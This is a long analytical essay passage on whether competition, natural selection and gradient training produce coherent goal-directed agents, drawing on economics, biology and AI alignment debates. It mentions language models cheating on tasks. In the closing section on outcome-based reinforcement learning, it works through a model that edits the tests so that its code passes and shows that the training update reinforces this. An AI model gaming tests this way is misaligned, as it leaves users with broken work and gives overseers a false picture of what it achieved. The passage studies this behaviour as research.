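Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant thought the question was not well specified, and suggested that part of the work was finding definitions that would make the answer true and useful. A system might count as having an agent-like architecture if it has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

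A giant lookup table, such as one that lists the best chess move for every position, seems to show that a system can perform well without containing a planner. Garrabrant replied that something had to produce the table. Perhaps nobody could fill it in without using a planner to find the moves. The claim would then be that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

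That version is harder to refute but less informative. One reader brought up the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Evolution could count as the agent that "searched" for the routine, using generations of ancestral wasps as its "world model", and Garrabrant was willing to include evolution. But if "search" and "world model" are that broad, almost nothing could violate the claim, and someone who wants to predict a particular wasp or AI system learns nothing from it about what is inside that system.

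Another reply is that a table grows quickly with the number of steps, because it needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation at each step, the table needs about a million rows for 20 steps and more than 10^30 for 100 steps. A program that calculates its answers can stay the same length however many steps it runs.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument quantitative. It allows the table to compress its entries as efficiently as possible, provided that it still stores every input and output. If someone tests a program on N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, the table has 2N entries and takes up at least

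2N × log₂(2N) bits

A program of one million bits that gives about 31,400 correct answers therefore cannot be a pure table. The post describes this as a very weak selection theorem. It rules out one structure but does not show which structure the program has.

Readers of the post objected that most real programs mix calculation with tables. For example, a program might divide its input by 10 and look up the square of the remainder in a ten-row table. The post's author answered that such a program has captured something important about the task, because it gives correct answers for inputs it was never given before, while a finite table has to fail somewhere outside its entries. Structure also matters for prediction, because two systems that behave identically in every test can behave differently in a new situation. One reader still thought that knowing which algorithm a program uses is almost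 always more important than knowing whether it is a table. That seems right for the convergence argument, which needs a planner with a goal, not just something shorter than a table.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to combine these ideas into one mathematical statement. For Altair, an agent has a world model that it updates as observations come in, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results. The proposed theorem would work as follows:

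1. Take a varied class of environments and a class of policies that includes tables, agents and everything else.
2. Run every policy in every environment for a fixed time and measure its performance.
3. Discard the policies that fall too far short of ideal performance, and those whose descriptions are too long.
4. Show that the remaining policies have at least a certain degree of agent structure, and that this minimum approaches that of an ideal agent as the time grows and the allowed shortfall and description length shrink.

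With such a theorem, someone who knew a model's size, running time and performance could calculate how much agent structure it must contain. But the environments must be varied, because simple rules can solve simple ones. For instance, following the left wall leads out of any maze without loops. The limit on length also can't be so strict that it excludes agents along with lookup tables.

Altair says that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "degree of agent structure", lack definitions. A class of policies might approach perfect performance without any agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that just as exciting. The limit on length also fits current practice poorly. Developers train networks with huge numbers of parameters, which leaves plenty of room for stored special cases, rather than looking for the shortest program that performs well.

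### Language models as tables of small circuits

An argument published online in early 2026 proposes that language models use this room in this way. In 2019, its author expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly and exploit every loophole. The models of early 2026 sometimes cheated on their tasks, but they seemed opportunistic. They tried one strategy after another and rarely used the details of a failure to design a better one.

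The proposed explanation is that a language model resembles a giant lookup table that stores small circuits, or short pieces of computation, instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow because a network's layers limit how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next piece of text. The circuits share parameters and can correct one another's errors and use one another's outputs. On this view, the model mostly recognizes which circuits suit a problem and runs them. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and infers that developers with enough computing power could make it safe by strengthening good circuits and removing bad ones.

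If this is right, a system can be very capable without much of the structure that Altair describes. It could still satisfy the theorems about world models, because an investigator could recover accurate probabilities from its choices even if its knowledge were spread across millions of circuits.

Critics accepted much of the description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and have small short-term memories, yet still pursue goals. Another noted that shallow circuits can be combined into any program, so the depth of each one does little to limit the whole. Several also questioned the claim that each new piece of text carries only about ten bits from one step to the next. A model can also use its internal states from earlier layers at earlier positions, which hold far more information.

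The author conceded that long written reasoning complicates the argument, since it lets a model perform many more steps in sequence. This is a serious gap, because a chess program's individual instructions are also simple, and the planning lies in how the program combines them. Showing that language models lack a planner would require describing how circuits work together over thousands of steps, but the author's evidence is mainly impressions of how models behave when they fail.

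## Whether competition between traders and firms favours consistent agents

Economists faced a similar puzzle about firms decades before anyone raised it about language models. They model firms as maximizing profit, but managers seldom know enough to do the calculations in the model. Economists usually answer that competition makes the managers' reasoning irrelevant.

### Survivors who never meant to maximize

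Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might take them for careful planners. Similarly, firms that make money survive, whatever their managers intended. An economist who knows what survival requires can therefore predict what the surviving firms will look like.

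Friedman (1953) was answering critics who said that businessmen do not and cannot behave as the theory of profit maximization requires. He thought their objection largely beside the point unless a rival theory made better predictions. He added that a business will prosper and grow if its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns, and that otherwise it will tend to lose resources and need outside money to keep going. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) reprints this last passage.

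Alchian's own claim was weaker. A firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible ones, and it has to beat only its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. Long survival may also be luck. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. We can therefore learn little about a firm's methods from its age unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

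When profits are uncertain, maximizing them can even cause a firm to fail. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners choose how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw. The policy that maximizes the expected discounted value of these withdrawals caps the firm's reserves, and a run of losses eventually exhausts them. Firms that keep more cash than this policy allows have some chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximize profit.

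### The bettor who maximizes and goes broke

The same conflict appears in a simple bet. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bettor can stake any fraction f of their wealth on heads at even odds. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, so a bettor who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything every time. After 20 bets, their expected wealth is 1.2^20 ≈ 38 times what they started with. But they end up with nothing unless every toss lands heads, which has probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. In that case they have about a million times their starting wealth.

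Over many bets, about 60 percent are wins. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | $1 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $4.50 |
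| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $7.49 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | $0 |

Staking 20 percent here follows the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. An expected utility maximizer would use the rule if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling of their wealth was worth the same to them.

The bettor who stakes everything also maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to wealth. Their preferences satisfy all the axioms, but they still go broke. Someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth because they think five is a lucky number will prosper. Blume and Easley make the general point that traders with rational rules can lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. Traders survive by treating wealth in a particular way, and coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so.

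A bettor saving for a hospital and one saving for racehorses must both stake 20 percent of their wealth to grow it as fast as possible, so their success reveals almost nothing about what they want the money for. But competition does favour goals that can wait over goals that require spending now. A bettor who follows the Kelly rule but spends 3 percent of their wealth between bets will see it shrink by about 1 percent a bet.

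### When accurate beliefs win

In a financial market, the odds depend on how the traders bet. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximize expected logarithmic wealth eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader maximizes expected logarithmic wealth, the most accurate forecasters need not be the most prosperous.

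The coin can illustrate why, even with fixed odds. Suppose two bettors have utility equal to the square root of wealth, which makes them stake more than a Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would. One correctly believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 and stakes 38 percent of her wealth, which grows by only 0.1 percent a bet. The other wrongly believes that the probability is 0.55 and stakes 20 percent, and his wealth grows by 2 percent a bet because his mistake offsets his tendency to stake too much.

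Sandroni's own result and a more general one in Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) are more favourable to accuracy. Both allow traders to choose how much to save and assume complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. If some traders have accurate beliefs and all are equally patient, only accurate traders survive in the long run. Traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, provided the total amount of goods in the economy stays within fixed limits.

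This happens because traders trade away consumption in futures they think unlikely for more consumption in futures they expect. Over time, the actual course of events becomes one that the mistaken traders thought very unlikely, and they have already sold nearly all their claims on it. A more cautious trader sells such claims more slowly, but this only delays the outcome.

For repeated independent events such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

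index = ln β − Σ p(s) ln(p(s) / b(s))

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight they give to the next period relative to this one, p(s) is the true probability of event s, and b(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. A trader who thinks the coin is fair has a second term of 0.02, so if their discount factor is 0.98, their index is about −0.040. A trader with accurate beliefs but a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. The more patient trader therefore drives out the accurate one, and prices come to reflect the mistaken belief that the coin is fair.

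These theorems assume that traders are already expected utility maximizers, so they show which coherent traders win, but not whether competition makes traders coherent. In a result that Blume and Easley describe, Condie comes closer to that question by studying ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a range of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the worst of them. When the economy as a whole faces risk and the true probabilities lie inside their range, these traders vanish in competition with expected utility maximizers who have accurate beliefs. If there is no such risk, they can survive by holding safe portfolios, although they have no effect on prices. So competition does remove these traders, but only where their aversion to ambiguity puts them at a disadvantage.

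Accurate traders can also lose out to inaccurate ones if some bets are unavailable. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can buy only a single asset. One knows that it will double their money, and the other thinks it will triple it. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2 percent in ten periods. The accurate trader could profit from the optimist's mistake only by betting against it, and the market offers no such bet. Blume and Easley admit the example is contrived, but real markets also lack many possible bets.

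The accurate trader in this example made no mistake. Given what they knew about the return, they preferred to spend more now and save less, and they did so. The convergence argument depends on competitive pressure removing dominated strategies, but here it removed a trader who was satisfying their own preferences as well as the market allowed.

### A market without a utility function

Even if competition left only consistent traders, the market they formed might not behave like one consistent agent. Wentworth wanted to know what a market's utility function was, because the coherence theorems seemed to imply that a market nobody could money-pump must have one. In his AXRP interview, he explains that such a market need not have a utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

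His example is a market whose traders hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares between them. For illustration, suppose Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and one quarter in Google, while Ben does the reverse. If they are equally rich, the two companies' shares have the same price, and the market will trade one Apple share for one Google share. If past trades have left Ann with $5 for every $1 of Ben's, $4 of every $6 is in Apple and $2 is in Google, so an Apple share costs as much as two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function over those totals could produce both exchange rates.

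In economics, a representative agent is a single agent that could stand in for a whole population. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) reviews theorems showing that standard assumptions about individual consumers place very few restrictions on their combined demand. A population of maximizers may choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, which a single maximizer would never do. Even a representative agent that makes the same choices as the population may prefer a situation that every individual considers worse. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2020) defines a representative agent as one whose preferences are a weighted average of the individuals' utilities. Such an agent can exist only if those utilities are linear in what each person receives, so that the hundredth unit is worth as much to a person as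 the first.

Wentworth argues in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that competition explains only half of coherence. Systems that hold valuable resources tend to become hard to money-pump, because somebody will take money from any system that can be pumped. Nobody profits, however, when a market passes up a gain because of its history. Soares replies that a market should have preferences about who gets what, not just about totals, but he accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps.

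In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell point out that a third party could profit from missed gains by drawing up the contract that captures them and charging the traders a share. They ask economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why those economists aren't rich yet. Part of the answer may be the difficulties that *Why Not Subagents?* itself lists. Traders who disagree about which offers are coming may find no contract that suits them all, and bargaining can break down. A market with millions of participants would have far more of both problems than two people choosing a pizza.

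### What buyers of AI agents pay for

Competition between AI developers works differently because customers do the selecting. In commercial use, an AI agent is a program that carries out the steps an instruction requires, such as comparing suppliers and placing an order. Customers keep the agents that finish the job. This rewards reliability on the tasks they pay for, but doesn't directly penalise flaws that those tasks never reveal. For example, a bookkeeping program with circular preferences about holiday destinations won't lose customers over them if nobody asks it to book a holiday.

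Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that this demand may stop well short of utility maximization. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximizer, including every human. A weak pseudo-agent makes some result much more likely but doesn't search for new ways to achieve it or modify itself to pursue it more consistently. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could do this reliably without any tendency to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes would lead it to reconsider its own design.

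At the other extreme, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68°F by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Buyers have a reason to want more goal-directedness, since it lets them hand over the planning as well as the work. But a powerful maximizer may cause damage whenever its goal differs slightly from what the buyer wanted. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall between the two extremes.

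One reply is that competition will keep pushing developers to build more agentic systems. The tidying robot fails when a door is blocked in a way its reflexes don't cover. A developer whose robot looks for another route will win customers from the first, and other developers will then have to match it. Each improvement is small and pays for itself, so this process could lead to a maximizer without any company deciding to build one. Buyers' caution won't always stop it, because some of the harm falls on other people. Grace accepts this last point and expects the market to produce more agency than is best for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

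How far the process goes depends on the work. A system that relies on reflexes may do a routine job well for years, but a job full of new obstacles favours a system that keeps looking for ways around them. Agents that negotiate prices with other companies' agents would face the strongest pressure toward coherence, since their opponents would profit from any inconsistency in their offers. Very capable systems could still be dangerous if this pressure left them imperfectly coherent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a case for catastrophic risk while trying not to rely on models of utility maximization.

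The reply is weaker as an argument that competition will give AI systems a sharply defined goal. Customers supply the goals, and a general-purpose product may have to raise one retailer's profits and then its competitor's. A system with a fixed goal of its own would be harder to sell for both jobs, unless that goal was to satisfy whoever was giving the instructions or the system had some other reason to follow them.

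## Natural selection and the difference between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

Natural selection has had far longer than any market to shape what survives, and the only measure that ultimately counts is how well an organism's traits spread its genes. If long pressure toward one measure made systems adopt that measure as their goal, living things should aim to spread their genes.

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring that organisms with its traits have on average in its environment, not the number it actually has. A deer killed by lightning may have been as fit as its siblings.

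Inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964, also takes in relatives. It starts with the offspring an organism would have without anyone's help. It then adds the extra offspring that the organism's own actions bring its relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its sister can raise three more. Its inclusive fitness changes by

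1/2 × 3 − 1 = +0.5

so selection can favour genes for helping, even though the helper has fewer chicks.

### Running what worked before

Natural selection cannot adjust what an animal does today. According to Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, it built the animal's traits without any information about the conditions the animal would meet. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, accordingly treats any statement that a trait is an adaptation as a claim about past environments. Behaviour helps an animal reproduce only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those traits. Tooby and Cosmides think that expecting behaviour to aid reproduction regardless of this resemblance confuses the process of selection with the mechanisms inside the animal. Selection slightly resembles goal-seeking because it keeps whatever increases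 reproduction, and some animals do contain mechanisms that seek goals, but those goals need not match what selection favours.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a line by the same two researchers and illustrates it with the taste for sugar. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed and left more descendants. People still have the taste, although sugar and fat are no longer scarce. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares the taste to a screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a new kind of screw, whatever its designer intended.

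A system can execute instructions and still maximize something. Deep Blue executed instructions that searched for strong chess positions. A hungry person searches for food, sometimes very cleverly, but nobody seems to contain a search for inclusive fitness.

Some anthropologists expected people to behave more like fitness maximizers. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems results from applying a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, to different circumstances. Contraception is hard to reconcile with this, because people use it to get the sex and affection they want without having children. A man who aimed to maximize his inclusive fitness would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him.

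Defenders of Dunbar's view can answer that parents with small families give each child a better start. But for one child to produce as many grandchildren as three would, that child must have three times as many children as each of the three, and a good education rarely increases family size that much.

### Grafen's maximizing organism

Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist at Oxford, has made the best case for treating organisms as maximizers. In his formal Darwinism project, he links the mathematics of changes in gene frequency to the mathematics of an individual choosing the best available action, without making claims about what animals want.

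The first part is the Price equation. In its simplest form, it states that selection changes a gene's frequency by the covariance between carrying the gene and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Take four asexual animals. Two carry a gene and have three offspring each, and two lack it and have one each. The average is two, so their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5:

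covariance = average of (relative fitness − 1) × (gene − 0.5) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The gene's frequency should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and six of the eight offspring do carry it.

In the second part, each individual has a set of possible actions and a quantity to maximize, which Grafen takes to be expected relative fitness. He proved that if every individual does as well as it can, selection changes no gene's frequency and no available alternative could spread. He also proved the converse. Grafen later extended the approach to inclusive fitness, assuming that an action's effects on different relatives add up.

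This is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's view. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball when a fox approaches may be doing the best thing available to it, and so acts as if it were maximizing fitness. It also rolls up in front of a car, because it was never aiming at fitness.

The proofs describe a population that has stopped changing and in which no available alternative would do better. They don't show that populations reach this state, and some cannot. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit none, half inherit one and a quarter inherit two. Selection therefore cannot give everyone the best combination, a single copy, however long it continues. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, cite this type of case as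 an obvious example in which selection does not produce the optimum.

"Selection maximizes fitness" can also mean several things. It may concern the population's average fitness or each organism's choice among its options, and it may describe the direction of change or the point where change stops. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four versions and finds that Grafen's results do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Behavioural ecologists could still use models of optimal foraging, but they would have to justify each one.

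### When an organism's genes disagree

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can learn something by treating an organism as an agent, provided that its evolved traits all serve one overall purpose. If some traits work against others, biologists cannot attribute a single goal to the whole organism.

Genes usually satisfy this condition because each has the same chance of reaching any given offspring, so all of them benefit when the organism reproduces. A few genes have a better chance than the rest. Suppose one reaches 90 percent of its carrier's offspring instead of the usual 50 percent, but reduces the number of offspring from ten to six. It leaves 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 copies on average, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for an ordinary gene, so it can spread while harming the organism. House mice carry genes that bias inheritance in this way.

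Conflict of this sort can even leave a lineage less fit than when it began. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, an experiment on yeast cells infected with a "Killer" virus, found that selection acted both on the viruses inside each cell and on the cells themselves. Newer types displaced older ones, yet the resulting populations were less fit than their ancestors, so selection cannot have been steadily increasing fitness on one fixed scale.

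Risk makes it even harder to say what an organism would be maximizing. Huneman and Martens discuss an example from Okasha in which a safe option always yields 5 and a risky one yields 9 or 1 with equal probability. We can treat these yields as numbers of offspring. If the weather determines the outcome for all the risky animals at once, over one good year and one bad year the safe type multiplies by 5 × 5 = 25 and the risky type by only 9 × 1 = 9. But if each animal's outcome is independent, a large risky population averages 5 every year and does as well as the safe one. An individual's odds are the same in both cases, so no utility function over its own number of offspring can explain why selection favors the safe type only in the first.

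Grafen's use of relative fitness solves this on paper. If half the population takes the risk, the population average is 7 in a good year and 3 in a bad one, so the two types score:

risky: (9/7 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.81
safe: (5/7 + 5/3) / 2 ≈ 1.19

When risk-takers are very rare, however, the average is 5 in both years and a risk-taker scores (9/5 + 1/5) / 2 = 1, the same as everyone else. So the value of the gamble depends on how many others take it. Okasha objects that an animal is very unlikely to adjust its choices to that number, and Huneman and Martens agree.

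### Choices that go in a circle

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal can maximize its fitness and still choose intransitively. In 2014, McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston published a foraging model with the same result. Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods:

- A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat.
- B provides 8 units and takes 5 minutes.
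- C provides 18 units and takes 10 minutes.

A and C disappear soon after the animal makes its first choice. B remains if it was there at the start. No new foods appear. The animal gets as much energy as it can in 20 minutes.

| Foods on offer | Best course | Energy | Best course starting with another food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A: 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times: 32 |
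| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing: 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times: 32 |

The animal picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, like the traveller who went round in circles by taxi. Adding B to the choice between A and C also makes the animal switch from A to C, even though it doesn't start with B. Yet these choices never lose it energy, and an animal with a fixed ranking of the three foods would sometimes go hungrier. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer's choice between house A and house B may depend on a third house, because each takes a different length of time to renovate.

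The inconsistency disappears when the options are whole sequences of foods instead of single foods. C followed by B twice is worth 34, B four times is worth 32, A is worth 20, and C alone is worth 18. That ranking is complete and transitive, and the animal always picks the highest-ranked sequence available. Huneman and Martens make this reply with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest accepts an invitation to tea, then declines it when the host offers cocaine as well. The guest's tastes have not changed, but the guest has learned something about the host from the second offer. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a LessWrong post about the 2014 model, explains the inconsistency in the same way.

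Redescription can make any behaviour look coherent, as the twitching robot showed, but it seems justified here because an investigator can measure energy without first knowing what the animal will choose, and the fuller description predicts choices from other menus. The model therefore does not undermine the second premise of the convergence argument. It does show that someone who watched the animal choose between single foods, without knowing how long B would last, would wrongly conclude that the animal was incoherent.

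An animal's condition can mislead observers in a similar way. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which adding an inferior option changed starlings' choices. The effect appeared only when the birds' energy reserves also differed between the tests.

Other violations are harder to explain away. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, about twice as many worms went to odour A as to odour B when the third option was an odourless liquid. When a third odour replaced the liquid, about twice as many went to B as to A, and only about 10 percent went to the new odour. The worms' preferences among three odours also formed a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The cause is how odours affect one another's signals inside single sensory neurons, not a forecast of future food.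 Hummingbirds' choices between two flowers can also shift when a third is added, and Bateson (2002) takes such results as evidence that animals compare options with one another instead of giving each an absolute value.

Sometimes an inconsistent rule is the best one that a brain can run. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found that intransitive choices can improve accuracy when neural noise disturbs a decision. In their account, the brain gives less weight to whichever option is behind at a given moment. Suppose it compares three options on three features and ignores the lower score each time:

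A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3), C = (1, 3, 2)

A then beats B by 5 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 3. This cycle is harmless because all three options have the same total, 6. When one option is better, the same rule widens the gap between the options, so later noise is less likely to reverse the choice. The inconsistency comes from the rule itself, so a fuller description of the options would not remove it. Selection would keep the rule because, as with the limited machines discussed earlier, no consistent rule that the brain could run does better.

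Biologists can abuse that kind of explanation, because almost any foolish choice might be a by-product of a rule that worked well somewhere else. Huneman and Martens warn that such an explanation is ad hoc until models and measurements support it. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also notes that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in both human and animal data. For example, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked females from a diverse set of genetic lines in a consistent order and had more offspring by following it.

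Biology offers qualified support for the idea that strong optimization produces crisp behaviour. Selection pushes common, consequential choices toward consistency, and an exact model of maximization often predicts them well, but only in the conditions that shaped the animal. The evidence for crisp structure is weaker, since the same pressure produced both a worm with 302 neurons and a person with a long-term plan. The evidence for a crisp goal is weakest, because billions of years of selection for fitness have produced no known organism that pursues fitness as its goal, except perhaps a few people who have learned about it. The animals that plan best have many goals.

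### Whether selection had a fair chance

Defenders of convergence can reply that natural selection is a weak optimizer. Yudkowsky has argued that it adds very little information per generation. If a couple has four offspring and two survive to breed, selection supplies at most log₂(4/2) = 1 bit per generation. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 7 million years ago, or some 280,000 generations at 25 years each. At that rate, selection could have added at most only 35 kilobytes to the human lineage since then.

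The true limit is probably higher. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which lets selection act on many of them at once, and the physicist David MacKay calculated that this can greatly raise the rate. Chance lowers it, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. Even so, an organism's whole life provides only a weak signal about each gene, so selection can't easily fine-tune the organism's goals.

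The other reply is that planning evolved late. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes evolution as first producing behaviours directly, such as growing toward light. Later it gave animals drives like hunger, and the animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. An organism cannot want inclusive fitness before it can represent the idea, and nobody defined the idea until 1964. Until very recently, then, there was no such desire for selection to favour, and wanting food, sex and the safety of one's children promoted fitness well enough.

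This weakens the evidence against convergence but is not evidence for it. Selection could also strengthen the wish for children in future generations. Suppose that one person in 100 wants children enough to double the size of their family, and that all their children inherit this wish. The ratio of people with the wish to people without it starts at 1 to 99 and doubles each generation. After seven generations it is 128 to 99, so 56 percent of people have the wish. Real traits are inherited far less reliably, but contraception does create this kind of selection pressure.

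Even so, the winners would want children rather than inclusive fitness, and might have no interest in their cousins' children or in sperm banks. Selection could then favour further desires that narrowed the gap between what people want and what increases their fitness, but each would bring a smaller gain than the last, until genetic drift outweighed it. Stronger selection would narrow the gap further, but people could still want several separate things.

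### Whether evolution is a fair model of gradient training

Yudkowsky, Soares and others use human evolution as a warning about AI. Evolution selected for fitness and produced humans who want other things, so training a network to score well may produce a system that wants something other than the score. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the comparison in several essays in 2023, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

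Pope's main objection is that the comparison matches gradient training with the wrong process. Evolution shapes a genome, not the connections in an adult brain. The genome lays down a rough brain plan, a way of learning and a set of built-in rewards, and the brain then learns from its own experience. Gradient training changes the network's connections directly, so it is closer to the learning a brain does during one life. Evolution is more like a developer who tries out different network designs and reward rules and keeps the ones that work.

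On Pope's account, the taste for ice cream shows a system learning to like what its training rewarded. Modern people grow up with ice cream, their brains reward them for eating it, and they learn to want it. The usual explanation is that evolution trained people in one environment and they went on pursuing the wrong thing when the environment changed, but Pope argues that no ancestral human was ever trained and then moved to the modern world. If Pope is right, the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

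The title of Pope's essay refers to a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. People who expect this often point to how quickly humans overtook other animals. Pope attributes that leap to culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned instead of starting almost from nothing. AI training already carries what a model learns from one step to the next, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

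These objections are strong against using evolution to predict how often or how badly training will go wrong. They are weaker against the claim that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that pursues another, since one example is enough to show that this is possible. AI development also has an outer selection process comparable to evolution. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, that constrains a faster learner inside. Developers run such a process when they discard one model and release another, and they select on results that training may never have measured.

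The difference in precision matters more for convergence. Natural selection compares whole organisms, whereas gradient training adjusts each parameter separately. As with the rare flaw discussed earlier, a process that traces mistakes to their sources more precisely corrects them after far fewer trials, so gradient training should remove many mismatches that evolution would leave in place.

Pope's preferred comparison doesn't settle how many goals a trained network will have, either. People learn from many rewards, such as food, warmth and company, and unsurprisingly end up with many goals. A network trained on a single score might end up with fewer. But no training process can correct behaviour in situations that never arise during training, however precisely it identifies the cause of each error. A network in such a situation, like the hedgehog in front of its first car, will act on whatever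 dispositions it happens to have.

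## What reinforcement learning on outcomes selects for

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train much of its skill at programming and mathematics through outcome-based reinforcement learning. This rewards the final result of a task rather than each step, so the model can use any method that works. If optimization pressure is turning any current systems into agents with one sharply defined goal, this training is a likely place for it to happen.

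### How the update works

The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and makes several attempts. Each attempt is a series of actions, which for a language model are pieces of text, including commands for a computer to run. A grader, usually another program, scores the result, for example by running tests on the repaired code. An update then changes the model's parameters so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the cycle starts again. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the quantity that this process increases as

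Σ E[R(x, y)], summed over all tasks x

Here y is an attempt at task x, R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the attempts the model might make.

The basic policy-gradient rule deals with one action at a time:

change in parameters = step size × G × (direction that makes the action more likely)

G is the return, the sum of the rewards after the action, with later rewards usually counting for less. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, developers of language models normally give a single reward at the end of an attempt. Every action then has the same return, so a pointless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. The difference between the two steps appears only over many attempts.

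Suppose a model edits the faulty program in 90 percent of its attempts and edits the test in the other 10 percent. To keep the example simple, let one parameter control this choice: the log-odds of editing the test, which start at ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20. If an attempt that edits the test scores 1, an update with a step size of 1 gives

−2.20 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.30

which corresponds to a probability of about 21 percent. After one success, the model is twice as likely to edit the test. If the attempt had scored 0, this rule would have changed nothing, although many practical versions compare each score with the average of several attempts and make below-average actions less likely.

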